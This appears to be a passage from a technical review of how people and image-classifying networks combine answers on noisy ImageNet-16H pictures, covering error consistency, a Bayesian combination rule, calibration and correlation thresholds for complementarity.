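Klein and colleagues applied their method to model-vs-human, a benchmark with 52 networks and 17 kinds of altered pictures, including phase noise. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than any network was with people. The most humanlike network was a vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match pictures with captions. The order of the others is much less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors. In Brain-Score, a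 ranking of networks by their similarity to brains and human behavior, any of the top ten could have been second. The intervals for phase noise alone were even wider, so the benchmark can't show which network shares the fewest errors with people on such pictures.

Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about broad families of networks. Models trained on both images and text failed most like people overall. Convolutional networks were more humanlike than vision transformers on moderately distorted pictures, but less so on strongly distorted ones. None came close to being as consistent with people as people were with each other. Among equally accurate models, the one that fails least like people complements them best, because a human partner can correct more of its errors.

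κ is harder to interpret for the strongest networks because they are more accurate. Li and colleagues also used κ for their artificial distortions. On their pictures covered in geometric shapes, EVA was right 81% of the time and the average person 34%, so κ over all distortion strengths together can't exceed 0.22, even if EVA recognizes every picture that people do. A low κ here would be weak evidence that EVA sees differently from people. It also wouldn't mean that a person could usefully assist EVA, since the person may recognize almost no pictures that EVA misses.

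The analyses from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover networks that are several years old, and none reports κ for the leading multimodal models of late 2026.

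## Combining the two answers at each noise level

A person and a network can correct each other's errors only if there is some way to tell who is right when they disagree. A vote with fixed weights can't do this, because with only two voters the one with the larger weight always wins, and the pair is exactly as accurate as that voter alone. To be more accurate than either alone, the pair has to use the person's answer for some images and the network's for others.

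### The combination rule

The rule of Kerrigan and colleagues uses the network's probabilities together with a record of the mistakes people typically make. It has three steps:

1. Take the network's calibrated probability for each category.
2. Multiply it by the chance that a person would give the observed label if that category were the true one.
3. Divide every product by their total, so that the results add up to 1. The category with the largest result is the pair's answer.

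If the person answers $i$, the pair's probability for category $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{C_{ij}\,m_j}{\sum_k C_{ik}\,m_k},$$

where $m_j$ is the network's calibrated probability for $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is how often people answer $i$ when the truth is $j$.

For the picture of a bear that a person called a dog, the network's calibrated probability for "bear" was 0.78, and the person and network's combined probability was 0.74. The study gives only these two numbers, and the other values in the table are made up to reproduce them.

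| Possible true category | Network's probability | Chance that a person says "dog" | Product | Pair's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.047 | 0.74 |
| Dog | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.017 | 0.26 |
| All others | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person's wrong answer "dog" barely lowers the probability of "bear", because people sometimes call bears dogs. It mainly rules out keyboards, boats and other things that nobody mistakes for a dog.

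The choice between "bear" and "dog" depends on comparing two ratios. The network assigns 0.78 to "bear" and 0.02 to "dog", a ratio of 39 to 1. A person is 14 times as likely to say "dog" when the image shows a dog as when it shows a bear. Since 39 is more than 14, the combined answer is "bear", the network's answer.

Noise makes the person's answer weaker evidence. Suppose people are right on a share $a$ of pictures and spread their errors evenly over the 15 wrong categories. Their answer then favors the category they chose over any other one by $15a/(1-a)$ to 1. With the human error rates in ImageNet-16H, that ratio is about 135 to 1 at 80 degrees of noise, 92 at 95 degrees, 50 at 110 degrees and 23 at 125 degrees. Under heavy noise, a network's answer can therefore overrule a person's at much lower confidence. Because real errors are not spread evenly, the rule uses a full table of confusions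 instead of a single accuracy.

The rule assumes that the person's label and the network's probabilities are independent among pictures of the same true category. This is probably not quite true in ImageNet-16H, especially under heavy noise. The combined answer can still be correct when the assumption fails, because errors in the combined probabilities often don't change which category has the highest one.

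Fitting the rule means estimating 240 independent confusion rates and one setting for the network's calibration. Kerrigan and colleagues start by assuming that people are as accurate as the network was on its training pictures, then adjust the confusion rates using labeled examples. They report that as few as ten examples can be enough for the combination to be more accurate than either the person or the network alone. Another version needs no correct labels. It estimates the true categories from the current settings, refits the settings to those estimates, and repeats. This would be useful for real noisy pictures, whose true categories are often unknown, but it requires more human answers.

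### Combined accuracy

For the main comparison, Kerrigan and colleagues fit the rule to about 5,100 human answers at each noise level and tested it on about 2,200 others. They averaged the results over 25 random splits. In the table, the gain is the better member's error rate minus the pair's, in percentage points.

| ω (degrees) | Errors with VGG-19 | Gain | Share of errors removed | Errors with GoogLeNet | Gain | Share of errors removed |
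|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6.0% | 4.0 | 40% | 6.8% | 3.2 | 32% |
| 95 | 7.9% | 4.7 | 37% | 9.7% | 4.4 | 31% |
| 110 | 11.6% | 3.9 | 25% | 14.1% | 5.0 | 26% |
| 125 | 19.6% | 2.4 | 11% | 22.6% | 4.5 | 16% |

Both pairs are complementary in the usual sense at every noise level. The study did not combine two people or two networks, so these results don't show whether the pairs also meet the stricter condition of complementarity over like pairs.

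The error rate for the VGG-19 pair at 80 degrees is 6.6% in the study's main text but 6.0% in its detailed results. Using the higher figure would lower that gain to 3.4 points without changing the overall pattern. Two other calibration methods produced somewhat less accurate pairs, but the gain still peaked at 95 degrees with VGG-19 and at 110 with GoogLeNet.

Chance could explain small differences between the gains. If the pair is right and its better member wrong, or the reverse, on a tenth of 1,200 photographs, the gain has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The change from 5.0 to 4.5 points with GoogLeNet could easily be chance, and even the fall from 4.7 to 2.4 with VGG-19 might be. The fall in the share of errors removed, from 40% to 11%, is too large to be chance.

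The researchers fit the rule separately at each noise level, so the results also depend on knowing how noisy each picture is. A rule fit to a mixture of levels would give the person's answer too little weight on clear pictures and too much on very noisy ones.

### Why the gain can both rise and fall

With GoogLeNet, the gain rises from 3.2 points at the lightest noise to 4.5 at the heaviest, where each point is one more picture out of 100 that the pair gets right. Over the same range, the share of errors that the pair removes falls by half, because the better member's error rate grows much faster than the gain, from 10.0% to 27.1%. This share measures how well the pair corrects errors.

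The choice of baseline matters even more. The next table compares each pair with each of its members separately, again in percentage points.

| ω (degrees) | VGG-19 pair over the person | VGG-19 pair over VGG-19 | GoogLeNet pair over the person | GoogLeNet pair over GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 95 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| 110 | 11.4 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| 125 | 20.1 | 2.4 | 17.2 | 4.5 |

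As noise increases across the sweep, the benefit of adding VGG-19 to the person grows fivefold, while the benefit of adding a person to VGG-19 falls by half. A study that compares the pair with only one of its members would miss one of these trends.

At each noise level, the gain over the better member is the smaller of the gains over the person and over the network, so it should be largest where the two are equally accurate. If error rates change steadily between the measured levels, the gain peaks at about 4.9 points near 86 degrees with VGG-19 and at about 6.4 points near 102 degrees with GoogLeNet. The GoogLeNet peak is higher than any measured gain because it falls between two tested levels.

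The right baseline depends on whether VGG-19 or people already label the pictures. If VGG-19 does and the question is whether to pay people as well, only the gain over VGG-19 matters. Labeling one more picture correctly takes about 20 human answers at 80 degrees and about 41 at 125 degrees. If people already label the pictures, adding the network helps most on the noisiest ones.

### How much of the headroom the pair uses

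Headroom is the most that choosing between the answers of people and VGG-19 could gain. If their errors were independent, it would equal the error rate of the more accurate of the two multiplied by the other's accuracy. At 80 degrees, that is 9.99% × 88.9%, or 8.9 percentage points, and the pair's gain of 4.0 points is 45% of it. The table repeats this calculation for each noise level and adds the share of headroom gained for two higher values of error consistency (κ).

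| ω (degrees) | Headroom if errors are independent | Share used | Share used if κ = 0.2 | Share used if κ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.9 points | 45% | 57% | 78% |
| 95 | 10.8 points | 43% | 55% | 76% |
| 110 | 11.9 points | 33% | 44% | 69% |
| 125 | 13.3 points | 18% | 28% | 55% |

If errors are independent, the headroom for correction grows with noise, but the pair uses a shrinking share of it. With GoogLeNet, the share falls less, from 37% to 27%. The actual headroom, however, depends on how often people and the network fail on the same pictures. If κ rises from 0.2 at 80 degrees to 0.4 at 125, the pair uses 57% of the headroom at the first level and 55% at the last. Its gain would then fall almost entirely because there are fewer errors it could correct.

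The shares are also approximate because the rule sometimes finds the right category when both members are wrong, which headroom doesn't count.

On other tasks, headroom can be far below what independent errors would give. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. The model got 68.9% of the test questions right, and the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9%. Independent errors would give a headroom of about 15.5 points, but the people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Some of the overlap in errors comes from pooling tasks of different difficulty, since both the people and the model did badly on the hardest set. Pooling the noise levels of ImageNet-16H would inflate the overlap in the same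 way.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues then tried to choose between the two answers by confidence, for example by using the person's answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. This gained 0.4 points, about 5% of the headroom. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when to use the person's answer. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* reports limited success in creating more headroom with prompts meant to make a model's errors negatively correlated with people's.

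Choosing between the two answers should become harder as noise increases. If errors are independent, only the person is right on 10.0% of pictures at 80 degrees, and only VGG-19 is right on 8.9%. When exactly one of them is right, it is almost as likely to be VGG-19 as the person, so even weak evidence about which is right can improve on always trusting the same one.

At 125 degrees, only VGG-19 is right on 31.0% of pictures, and only the person is right on 13.3%. When exactly one of them is right, siding with the person is now wrong about 70% of the time, unless there is specific evidence against the network. That evidence is also weaker, because the person's label favors its own category by only about 23 to 1. Both are wrong on another 8.8% of pictures, where choosing between their answers cannot help.

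Kerrigan and colleagues also tested a version of the rule that uses only the network's label and a table of its typical confusions. With VGG-19, this version beat the better of the person and the network by 3.2 points at 80 degrees, 3.6 at 95, 1.4 at 110 and 0.2 at 125. Knowing which mistakes each tends to make is therefore enough for most of the full rule's gain at the lightest noise, but almost all of the gain at the heaviest noise depends on the network's probabilities for the individual picture.

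### What confidence adds

Steyvers and colleagues measured the value of confidence with a different model. It assigns the person and the network each a hidden score for every category, and the true category's score tends to be higher. The person's label and rating of low, medium or high confidence depend on that person's scores, while the network's probabilities give its scores directly. The model also estimates the correlation between the two sets of scores, so it does not have to assume they are independent.

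They switched three kinds of information on and off: the network's confidence, the person's confidence, and an error model that corrects for the mistakes the network and the person typically make in each category. The accuracies are averages over pairs with each of the five network designs.

| ω (degrees) | Accuracy with none of the three | Accuracy with all three | Improvement | Share of errors removed |
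|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 89.5% | 93.3% | 3.8 points | 36% |
| 95 | 85.8% | 90.6% | 4.8 points | 34% |
| 110 | 76.9% | 85.0% | 8.1 points | 35% |
| 125 | 63.6% | 74.8% | 11.2 points | 31% |

The improvement in percentage points triples from the lightest noise to the heaviest because there are more errors to correct. The three kinds of information together remove about a third of the errors at every noise level. At light noise, the two members usually agree on the right answer, so confidence rarely affects the combined answer. At heavy noise, they disagree far more often.

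The three overlap and differ in value. The next table shows how many percentage points each adds alone, and how many it adds when the model already has the other two.

| Information | Alone, ω = 80 | Alone, ω = 125 | On top of the others, ω = 80 | On top of the others, ω = 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 3.0 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Person's confidence | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Error model | 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

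At 125 degrees, asking people how sure they are adds 5.0 points of accuracy if nothing else is available, but only 1.0 if the rule already has the network's probabilities and the error model. This suggests that the rule of Kerrigan and colleagues loses little by leaving out people's ratings. Still, a rating takes only a second click, so collecting it may be worthwhile for the extra point.

The network's confidence is probably more useful than a person's because it covers all 16 categories and so shows which alternatives are plausible, whereas a person rates only the category they chose.

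Yáñez and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the same pictures. Their rule is a logistic regression, which multiplies each member's answer by its confidence and a learned weight, then adds the results. In its basic form, each member contributes only the chosen label and one confidence value. Setting every confidence to 1 made no significant difference to human–network teams at 125 degrees, and it improved network-only teams.

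This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result. If the regression uses only one confidence value from the network, it lacks the information about alternative answers that makes the full list of probabilities so useful. The test was also insensitive. With five networks, there are 15 possible teams of a person and one or two networks. The researchers compared the average accuracy of these teams with and without confidence, apparently without pairing the two results for each team. Differences between a weak network like AlexNet and a strong one like VGG-19 could easily hide an effect of one or two points.

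Confidence also matters more in some tasks than in others. When Yáñez and colleagues had people and language models pick the real abstract of a neuroscience study over an altered one, ignoring confidence clearly reduced accuracy. Without it, teams that included a person no longer reliably beat teams of language models.

At the 125-degree noise level, adding a person to one or two networks improved accuracy in every case, although most of the networks were more accurate than people. Teams with a person still beat teams of networks alone when confidence wasn't used to combine their answers, but by a smaller margin.

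### Calibrating the network for a pair

Kerrigan and colleagues calibrate the network by temperature scaling, which replaces its probabilities with

$$m_j^{(T)} = \frac{m_j^{1/T}}{\sum_k m_k^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the network's probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Their order stays the same, so the network's own accuracy does not change. The pair's accuracy can change because the temperature sets how much weight the network's evidence gets relative to the person's. At a very high temperature, the network's probabilities are almost equal and the pair follows the person, while at a very low one the pair always follows the network.

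Suppose an overconfident network favors "bear" over "dog" by 1,000 to 1, and calibrating it with a temperature of 1.5 reduces this to 100 to 1. At 80 degrees of noise, a person's answer of "dog" counts for about 135 to 1 in favor of "dog", so calibration changes the combined answer from "bear" to "dog". At 125 degrees, the person's answer counts for only about 23 to 1, so the combined answer is "bear" with or without calibration. Calibration should therefore matter less as noise increases, which is consistent with the results.

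| ω (degrees) | VGG-19 pair, uncalibrated | VGG-19 pair, calibrated | GoogLeNet pair, uncalibrated | GoogLeNet pair, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| 95 | 9.0% | 7.9% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 110 | 12.6% | 11.6% | 14.8% | 14.1% |
| 125 | 19.5% | 19.6% | 23.1% | 22.6% |

These are error rates, so calibration removes 1.5 points of error with VGG-19 at the lightest noise and nothing at the heaviest.

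Kerrigan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the pair's accuracy that shows why two equally accurate networks can make unequal partners. If $y$ is the true category and $i$ is the person's answer, the pair is certain to be right whenever

$$\frac{m_y}{1-m_y}\cdot\frac{C_{iy}}{1-C_{iy}} > 1.$$

When the person answers correctly and people recognize 90% of such pictures, the pair is certain to be right if the network assigns the true category a probability above 10%. If people recognize only 60%, the probability must be above 40% to guarantee this. The pair can still be right below these thresholds, but a network that leaves some probability on the true category when it errs is clearly more useful to combine with a person. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether a network does this.

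In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that the best-calibrated version of VGG-19 was never the best partner for a person, whether they judged the pair by its accuracy, its calibration or the probability it gave to the true category. They used the network's answers to the ImageNet-16H pictures at 80 degrees and varied the temperature over a wide range. For each temperature, they combined the network with one randomly drawn human answer per picture, using the same rule as Kerrigan and colleagues.

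They attribute this to the rule counting some evidence twice, because the person and the network look at the same picture. For example, a picture may be so ambiguous that 60% of pictures like it show bears and 40% show dogs, and a perfectly calibrated network gives those probabilities. A person who says "dog" has seen the same ambiguous shape and adds no information. But with the confusion rates from the earlier example, the rule raises the probability of "dog" from 0.40 to 0.90, so the pair answers "dog" with high confidence and is wrong 60% of the time.

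Nalisnick and colleagues tested this explanation on photographs of skin lesions, using other trained models in place of the human expert. When the simulated expert knew only the patient's age, sex and the location of the lesion, the best-calibrated image network gave the best pair on all three measures. When the expert was a copy of the image network, the pair was most accurate with the worst-calibrated network. The expected pattern held in 55 of 56 comparisons when they added random errors or a habitual bias to the experts' answers. Real doctors may behave differently from these models, but the contrast between the two cases supports the explanation. ImageNet-16H resembles the second case, in which expert and network share the same information, because people and networks see identical pixels.

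Kerrigan and colleagues tested one method of calibrating the network, and it usually gave better results than leaving the network uncalibrated. The method chooses the temperature that makes the true labels most probable, which is not necessarily the one that best matches confidence to accuracy. At the 80-degree noise level, it reduced VGG-19's average gap between confidence and accuracy only from 8.5 to 7.2 points. For a person and a network together, it may be better to choose the temperature that gives the highest combined accuracy on labeled examples at each noise level.

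Double counting probably gets worse with noise. After calibration, VGG-19's gap between confidence and accuracy stays at about 7 points at all four noise levels, but the pair's gap grows from 4.0 to 8.5 points. With GoogLeNet, the pair's gap grows from 3.1 to 8.0 points, while the network's grows only from 4.5 to 6.5. The pair's confidence therefore matches its accuracy more closely than the network's does under light noise, but less closely under heavy noise.

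This matters if someone uses the pair's confidence to decide, for example, which pictures need a second human opinion. Applying temperature scaling again, to the pair's probabilities, reduces the gap at 125 degrees to 4.5 points with VGG-19 and 3.4 with GoogLeNet. It does not change any of the pair's answers.

The rule also needs more labeled data when noise is heavy. At 80 degrees, the pair is about as well calibrated with ten labeled examples as with 5,000. At 125 degrees, using only ten raises the pair's calibration gap from 8.5 to 10.2 points with VGG-19 and from 8.0 to 11.3 with GoogLeNet. This is probably because the rule starts by assuming that people are as accurate as the network was in training, which is far too optimistic when people get 40% of the pictures wrong.

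## Predicting when an accuracy gap cancels the benefit

At the heaviest noise, VGG-19 is almost 18 points more accurate than people. If its lead kept growing, a second network would eventually become a better partner for it than a person. To calculate where this happens, Steyvers and colleagues used the same hidden-score model as they did to measure the value of confidence.

### Hidden scores and their correlation

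On average, the true category's hidden score is $d_H$ standard deviations higher than the others for the person and $d_M$ higher for the network. The rest is random variation, which the person and the network partly share. If an ambiguous shape raises a person's score for "bear" on a picture of a dog, it tends to raise the network's score for "bear" too. The correlation $\rho_{HM}$ measures how strongly the two scores for the same category vary together.

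The hidden correlation covers all the scores, including those on pictures that both classify correctly, whereas κ only compares whether two answers are right.

At 80 degrees of noise, with networks fine-tuned for one pass, the estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. The estimates involving people are less certain, because a person gives only one label and one rating per picture. But the order of the correlations did not depend on this difference, since it stayed the same when the researchers reduced each network's output to one rough confidence level.

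The accuracy of a pair follows from the same integral as the accuracy of a single classifier, with a combined advantage $r$ in place of $d$. If all scores have the same variance, the combined advantages are

$$r_{HH} = d_H\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho_{HH}}},\qquad r_{MM} = d_M\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho_{MM}}},$$

$$r_{HM} = \sqrt{\frac{d_H^2+d_M^2-2\rho_{HM}\,d_H d_M}{1-\rho_{HM}^2}}.$$

Suppose a person and a network are each right on 77% of pictures, which is an advantage of about 2.6. If the correlation between them is 0.33, the pair is right on about 89%. Two equally accurate people with a correlation of 0.62 reach only about 84%, because they share more of their random variation.

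### How unequal the two can be

Complementarity over like pairs requires $r_{HM}$ to be larger than both $r_{HH}$ and $r_{MM}$. For a comparison across all noise levels and amounts of fine-tuning, Steyvers and colleagues set the correlations to 0.33 for a person and a network, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks, roughly what their model had inferred. Let $t = d_M/d_H$ be the network's advantage relative to the person's. The two conditions are then

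$$\frac{1+t^2-0.66\,t}{0.891} > 1.235 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1+t^2-0.66\,t}{0.891} > 1.170\,t^2.$$

The mixed pair does better than two people when $t$ is above 0.79 and better than two networks when $t$ is below 1.39, where a higher $t$ means a stronger network.

The width of this band depends heavily on how much the person and the network share. The table keeps the other two correlations fixed.

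| Correlation between person and network | Lowest ratio $t$ | Highest ratio $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 2.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.66 |
| 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.17 |

Even with no correlation, there are limits to how unequal the two can be. At 0.5, they have to be nearly equal.

### Where the four noise levels fall

To place the sweep in this band, accuracies have to be converted into advantages. The highest of 15 rival scores is approximately normal, with a mean of 1.74 and a standard deviation of 0.55. The true category wins when its score is higher than that, so

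$$d \approx 1.74 + \sqrt{1+0.55^2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}).$$

Applying this to the error rates that Kerrigan and colleagues measured gives the approximate values below. The last column is the range of network accuracies for which the mixed pair should beat both like pairs, given people's accuracy at that noise level.

| ω (degrees) | People's advantage | VGG-19's advantage | Ratio for VGG-19 | Ratio for GoogLeNet | Network accuracies inside the band |
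|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.20 | 3.13 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 75% to 99% |
| 95 | 2.97 | 3.05 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 70% to 98% |
| 110 | 2.58 | 2.90 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 60% to 95% |
| 125 | 2.04 | 2.62 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 45% to 83% |

Both networks stay inside the band at every noise level, but VGG-19 comes close to the upper edge. At 125 degrees it classifies 78% of pictures correctly, and the edge is at about 83%, where a second network would become a better partner than a person. If the correlation between person and network is 0.4 instead of 0.33, VGG-19 is already at the edge.

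The formula also overestimates the accuracy of pairs that include a person, because it assumes that the combining rule can use all 16 of the person's scores. For people and VGG-19, it predicts accuracies of about 97%, 96%, 92% and 84% from the lightest noise to the heaviest, but the pairs that Kerrigan and colleagues tested reached 94%, 92%, 88% and 80%. For two networks as good as VGG-19 at 125 degrees, the formula predicts about 83%, and its assumption holds because networks output all their scores. So at the heaviest noise, two strong networks might well beat the mixed pair's 80%, even though the ratio of 1.29 is inside the band.

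Steyvers and colleagues compared the predicted band with 320 observed cases, which covered four noise levels, four amounts of fine-tuning and 20 choices of two networks. In each choice, one network was the person's partner and the other completed the network pair. The mixed pair did best mainly when the person and the network had similar accuracy. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest design, was not always better than pairing two people.

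The 320 cases amount to far fewer than 320 independent tests, because they share the same photographs, human answers and five network designs. The prediction also assumes that the two networks in a pair are equally accurate, but the observed pairs combined different designs. So a person paired with AlexNet may be less accurate than AlexNet paired with VGG-19, even if the person and AlexNet are similarly accurate on their own.

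They also report that mixed pairs did especially well against like pairs at high noise, which seems to conflict with VGG-19 nearing the point where the accuracy gap cancels the benefit. The results probably differ because many of their networks had less fine-tuning than the ones Kerrigan and colleagues used. Yáñez and colleagues found that people were significantly more accurate than the five networks at 80 degrees. When networks start out less accurate than people, the accuracy gap first shrinks as noise increases. VGG-19 with long fine-tuning starts out about as accurate as people, so noise only widens the gap.

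### Separating shared errors from unequal accuracy

Heavier noise can change both how unequal a person and a network are and how many errors they share. Shi and colleagues separate the two with a quantity called excess joint error, which is how much more often both are wrong than they would be if their errors were independent. With error rates $e_H$ and $e_M$,

$$\text{headroom} = \min(e_H, e_M) - e_H e_M - \text{excess joint error}.$$

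If the two accuracies stay the same, each additional point of excess joint error therefore removes exactly one point of headroom.

The hidden-score model allows the same separation for complementarity over like pairs. The next table shows the mixed pair's predicted lead, in points, over the better like pair. The first column of results uses the real accuracies of people and VGG-19. The other two replace VGG-19 with an imaginary network that is exactly as accurate as people at every noise level.

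| ω (degrees) | Real accuracies, correlation 0.33 | Equal accuracies, correlation 0.33 | Equal accuracies, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 95 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 125 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 2.7 |

When accuracies are equal and the correlation is constant, the benefit of mixing grows with noise. VGG-19's growing accuracy lead is enough to make the benefit shrink after 95 degrees. A rising correlation could also cancel the growth, even with equal accuracies. If the correlation rose from 0.33 at the lightest noise to 0.5 at the heaviest, the mixed pair's lead would barely change, from 2.8 to 2.7 points. These numbers are too high for real people, for the reason given above, but the comparison between columns should be more reliable.

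The differently fine-tuned networks in ImageNet-16H make it possible to test this:

1. At each noise level, convert the accuracies of people and all 20 networks into advantages.
2. Pick the networks whose ratio to people is close to some fixed value, such as 1.
3. Combine each with people's answers and see how the gain changes with noise.
4. Estimate the correlation again for every pair, and compare pairs that have similar correlations.

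Step 2 uses the ratio because a gap in percentage points means different things at different accuracies. A network that is 5 points ahead of people has a ratio of about 1.13 when people are right on 90% of pictures, but about 1.07 when they are right on 60%. Step 4 is necessary because fine-tuning may change more than accuracy. In the experiments of Jang and colleagues, training on noise also made a network do poorly on the same pictures as people. The reverse comparison, testing the four versions of one design at a single noise level, is also useful because it changes the accuracy gap while the pictures and the human answers stay the same.

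In theory, a higher correlation can even help a very unequal pair. According to the formula, it lowers the pair's accuracy only while the ratio of the weaker member's advantage to the stronger member's is larger than the correlation. Suppose a person is guessing, but the random variation in their scores has a correlation of 0.9 with the network's. Subtracting the person's scores from the network's would then remove most of the network's noise, much as a second microphone that picks up only background noise can clean up a recording. This matters little in practice here, because people would have to report all 16 scores. Also, even at 125 degrees, people's advantage is 78% of VGG-19's, so any realistic increase in correlation would lower the pair's accuracy.

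### Is there a limit above which no rule helps?

The band above concerns the stricter condition. For the common one, beating the better member alone, the model has almost no limit. Some algebra gives

$$r_{HM}^2 - d_M^2 = \frac{(d_H-\rho_{HM}\,d_M)^2}{1-\rho_{HM}^2},$$

which is never negative and is zero only if $d_H$ is exactly $\rho_{HM}\,d_M$. A person therefore nearly always adds something to a better network, though it may be very little.

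Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim the opposite. They say that once the correlation between two classifiers' errors reaches a threshold $\rho^*$, no rule that uses only their answers and confidence can beat the better one. For tasks with two options they give

$$\rho^* \approx \frac{e^*\,(a_- - a^* + a^*a_-)}{e_H\,e_M},$$

where $a^*$ and $a_-$ are the higher and lower accuracy and $e^*$ is the lower error rate. They add that this reduces to $\rho^* \approx a$ when both accuracies equal $a$ and are close to 50%.

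With equal accuracies, the formula gives $a^2/(1-a)$, which equals $a$ only at 50%. It gives 2.25 at 75% and 3.2 at 80%, but a correlation can't be higher than 1, so the formula rules out nothing at these accuracies. Guo and colleagues nevertheless use $a$ as the threshold there. They say that two classifiers with 80% accuracy need an error correlation below 0.8, and that two radiologists with 75% accuracy and a correlation of 0.8 probably can't improve by combining their answers. They note in a footnote that the threshold depends on further quantities when accuracy is high, but they don't account for this in their examples. They also say that nearly perfect classifiers need a correlation close to zero, whereas a threshold of $a$ would rise toward 1.

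We can check the radiologist example using the study's assumption that each classifier's evidence is normally distributed. If the evidence of the two is also jointly normal, an error correlation of 0.8 at 75% accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.96 in the evidence. Adding the evidence then gives an accuracy of about 75.2%, compared with about 77.3% when the error correlation is 0.4. Combining the two is therefore nearly useless at an error correlation of 0.8, but it can still help slightly, and there is no threshold at 0.75.

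The formula for the best possible accuracy has a similar problem. It gives 90% for two classifiers with 80% accuracy, independent errors and uninformative confidence. But there would be no basis for choosing between these classifiers when they disagree, and according to the study's own proof, a gain requires informative confidence.

For more than two categories, Guo and colleagues divide the threshold by $\sqrt{K-1}$, where $K$ is the number of categories. This gives 0.19 for the 16 categories of ImageNet-16H, close to the 0.20 they report observing. That seems too low for a strict limit. Steyvers and colleagues found that two people were more accurate together than one person at 80 degrees. Huber and colleagues measured an average κ of 0.361 between people on noisy pictures, and κ is about the same as the correlation between two people's errors when they are equally accurate. If people in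 ImageNet-16H are similarly consistent, they benefit from combining their answers even though their errors are correlated well above 0.19.

The data clearly support a weaker claim, that strongly correlated errors leave little to gain. Combining answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points among the 2,153 human–network pairs below the threshold, but by only 0.3 points (95% interval −0.2 to 0.8) among the 1,847 pairs at or above it. An average close to zero doesn't rule out that some of those 1,847 pairs gained, or that a better rule for combining answers would have worked.

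A real threshold can appear when nobody knows how good the network is. Byun and Wilder, in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study numerical forecasts instead of categories. If the person knows how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, any information that isn't redundant helps. If the person knows only that the covariance between forecast and truth is at least $\delta$, a simple weighted combination is guaranteed to help only if

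$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{variance of the person's errors}}{\text{total variance of the person's forecasts}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. If $\delta$ is 0.4 and errors make up half of the variance in the person's forecasts, $\gamma$ must be below 0.2. If errors make up only a tenth, it must be below 0.04. The better the person is, the less overlap the guarantee tolerates.

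Ignoring the overlap between what the person and the AI know also limits when the team can beat both its members. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a worker who treats an AI's information as new when it partly repeats what she already knows. A weak AI then makes her less accurate, because it adds too little to make up for the double counting. As overlap grows, the AI has to be better before the team beats the worker alone, and a less capable AI can beat the team, so the team beats both over a narrower range of AI capability. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) also treats how much the AI's information adds to what the person already has as one of the main factors in whether assistance helps. Kerrigan and colleagues' rule ignores overlap too, so in principle it could fail in this way, although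 it beat both members at all four noise levels.

### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

Two networks with the same accuracy and the same overlap with people can still differ in usefulness. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, study how well a classifier's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The probability is 50% when confidence is useless for telling them apart and 100% when it separates them perfectly. This differs from calibration: a network that gives 99% confidence when it is right and 98% when it is wrong is badly calibrated, but its confidence separates the two perfectly.

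The basic model assumes the person is equally likely to be right on every picture. The combined answer is the network's if its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than the person, and the person's otherwise. One imaginary network is right on 70% of pictures, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with a probability of 85%. A second is right on 80%, but its confidence separates them with a probability of only 60%.

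| Person's accuracy | Combined with the first network | Combined with the second network |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.7% | 82.3% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

The less accurate network is the better partner for the more accurate person because it is easier to tell when to replace its answer. For the less accurate person, the network's own accuracy matters more. In ImageNet-16H, people's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% as noise increases, so the best partner at light noise may not be the best at heavy noise, even if the networks don't change.

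The calculation assumes that the person is just as accurate on pictures that are hard for the network as on any others. Noise makes this unlikely, because a picture with hardly any recognizable outline left is hard for both.

Li and Steyvers tested the model on ImageNet-16H. For each human–network pair, they replaced the person's three confidence ratings and the network's confidence with the accuracy measured at each level, then used whichever answer had the higher expected accuracy. Predicted and actual combined accuracy correlated at 0.92. After they controlled for individual accuracy, better separation was associated with higher combined accuracy for both people and networks. But the coefficient for networks was 0.07 in the real data, about half the 0.15 in the model's predictions. One reason could be that people and networks find some of the same images difficult.

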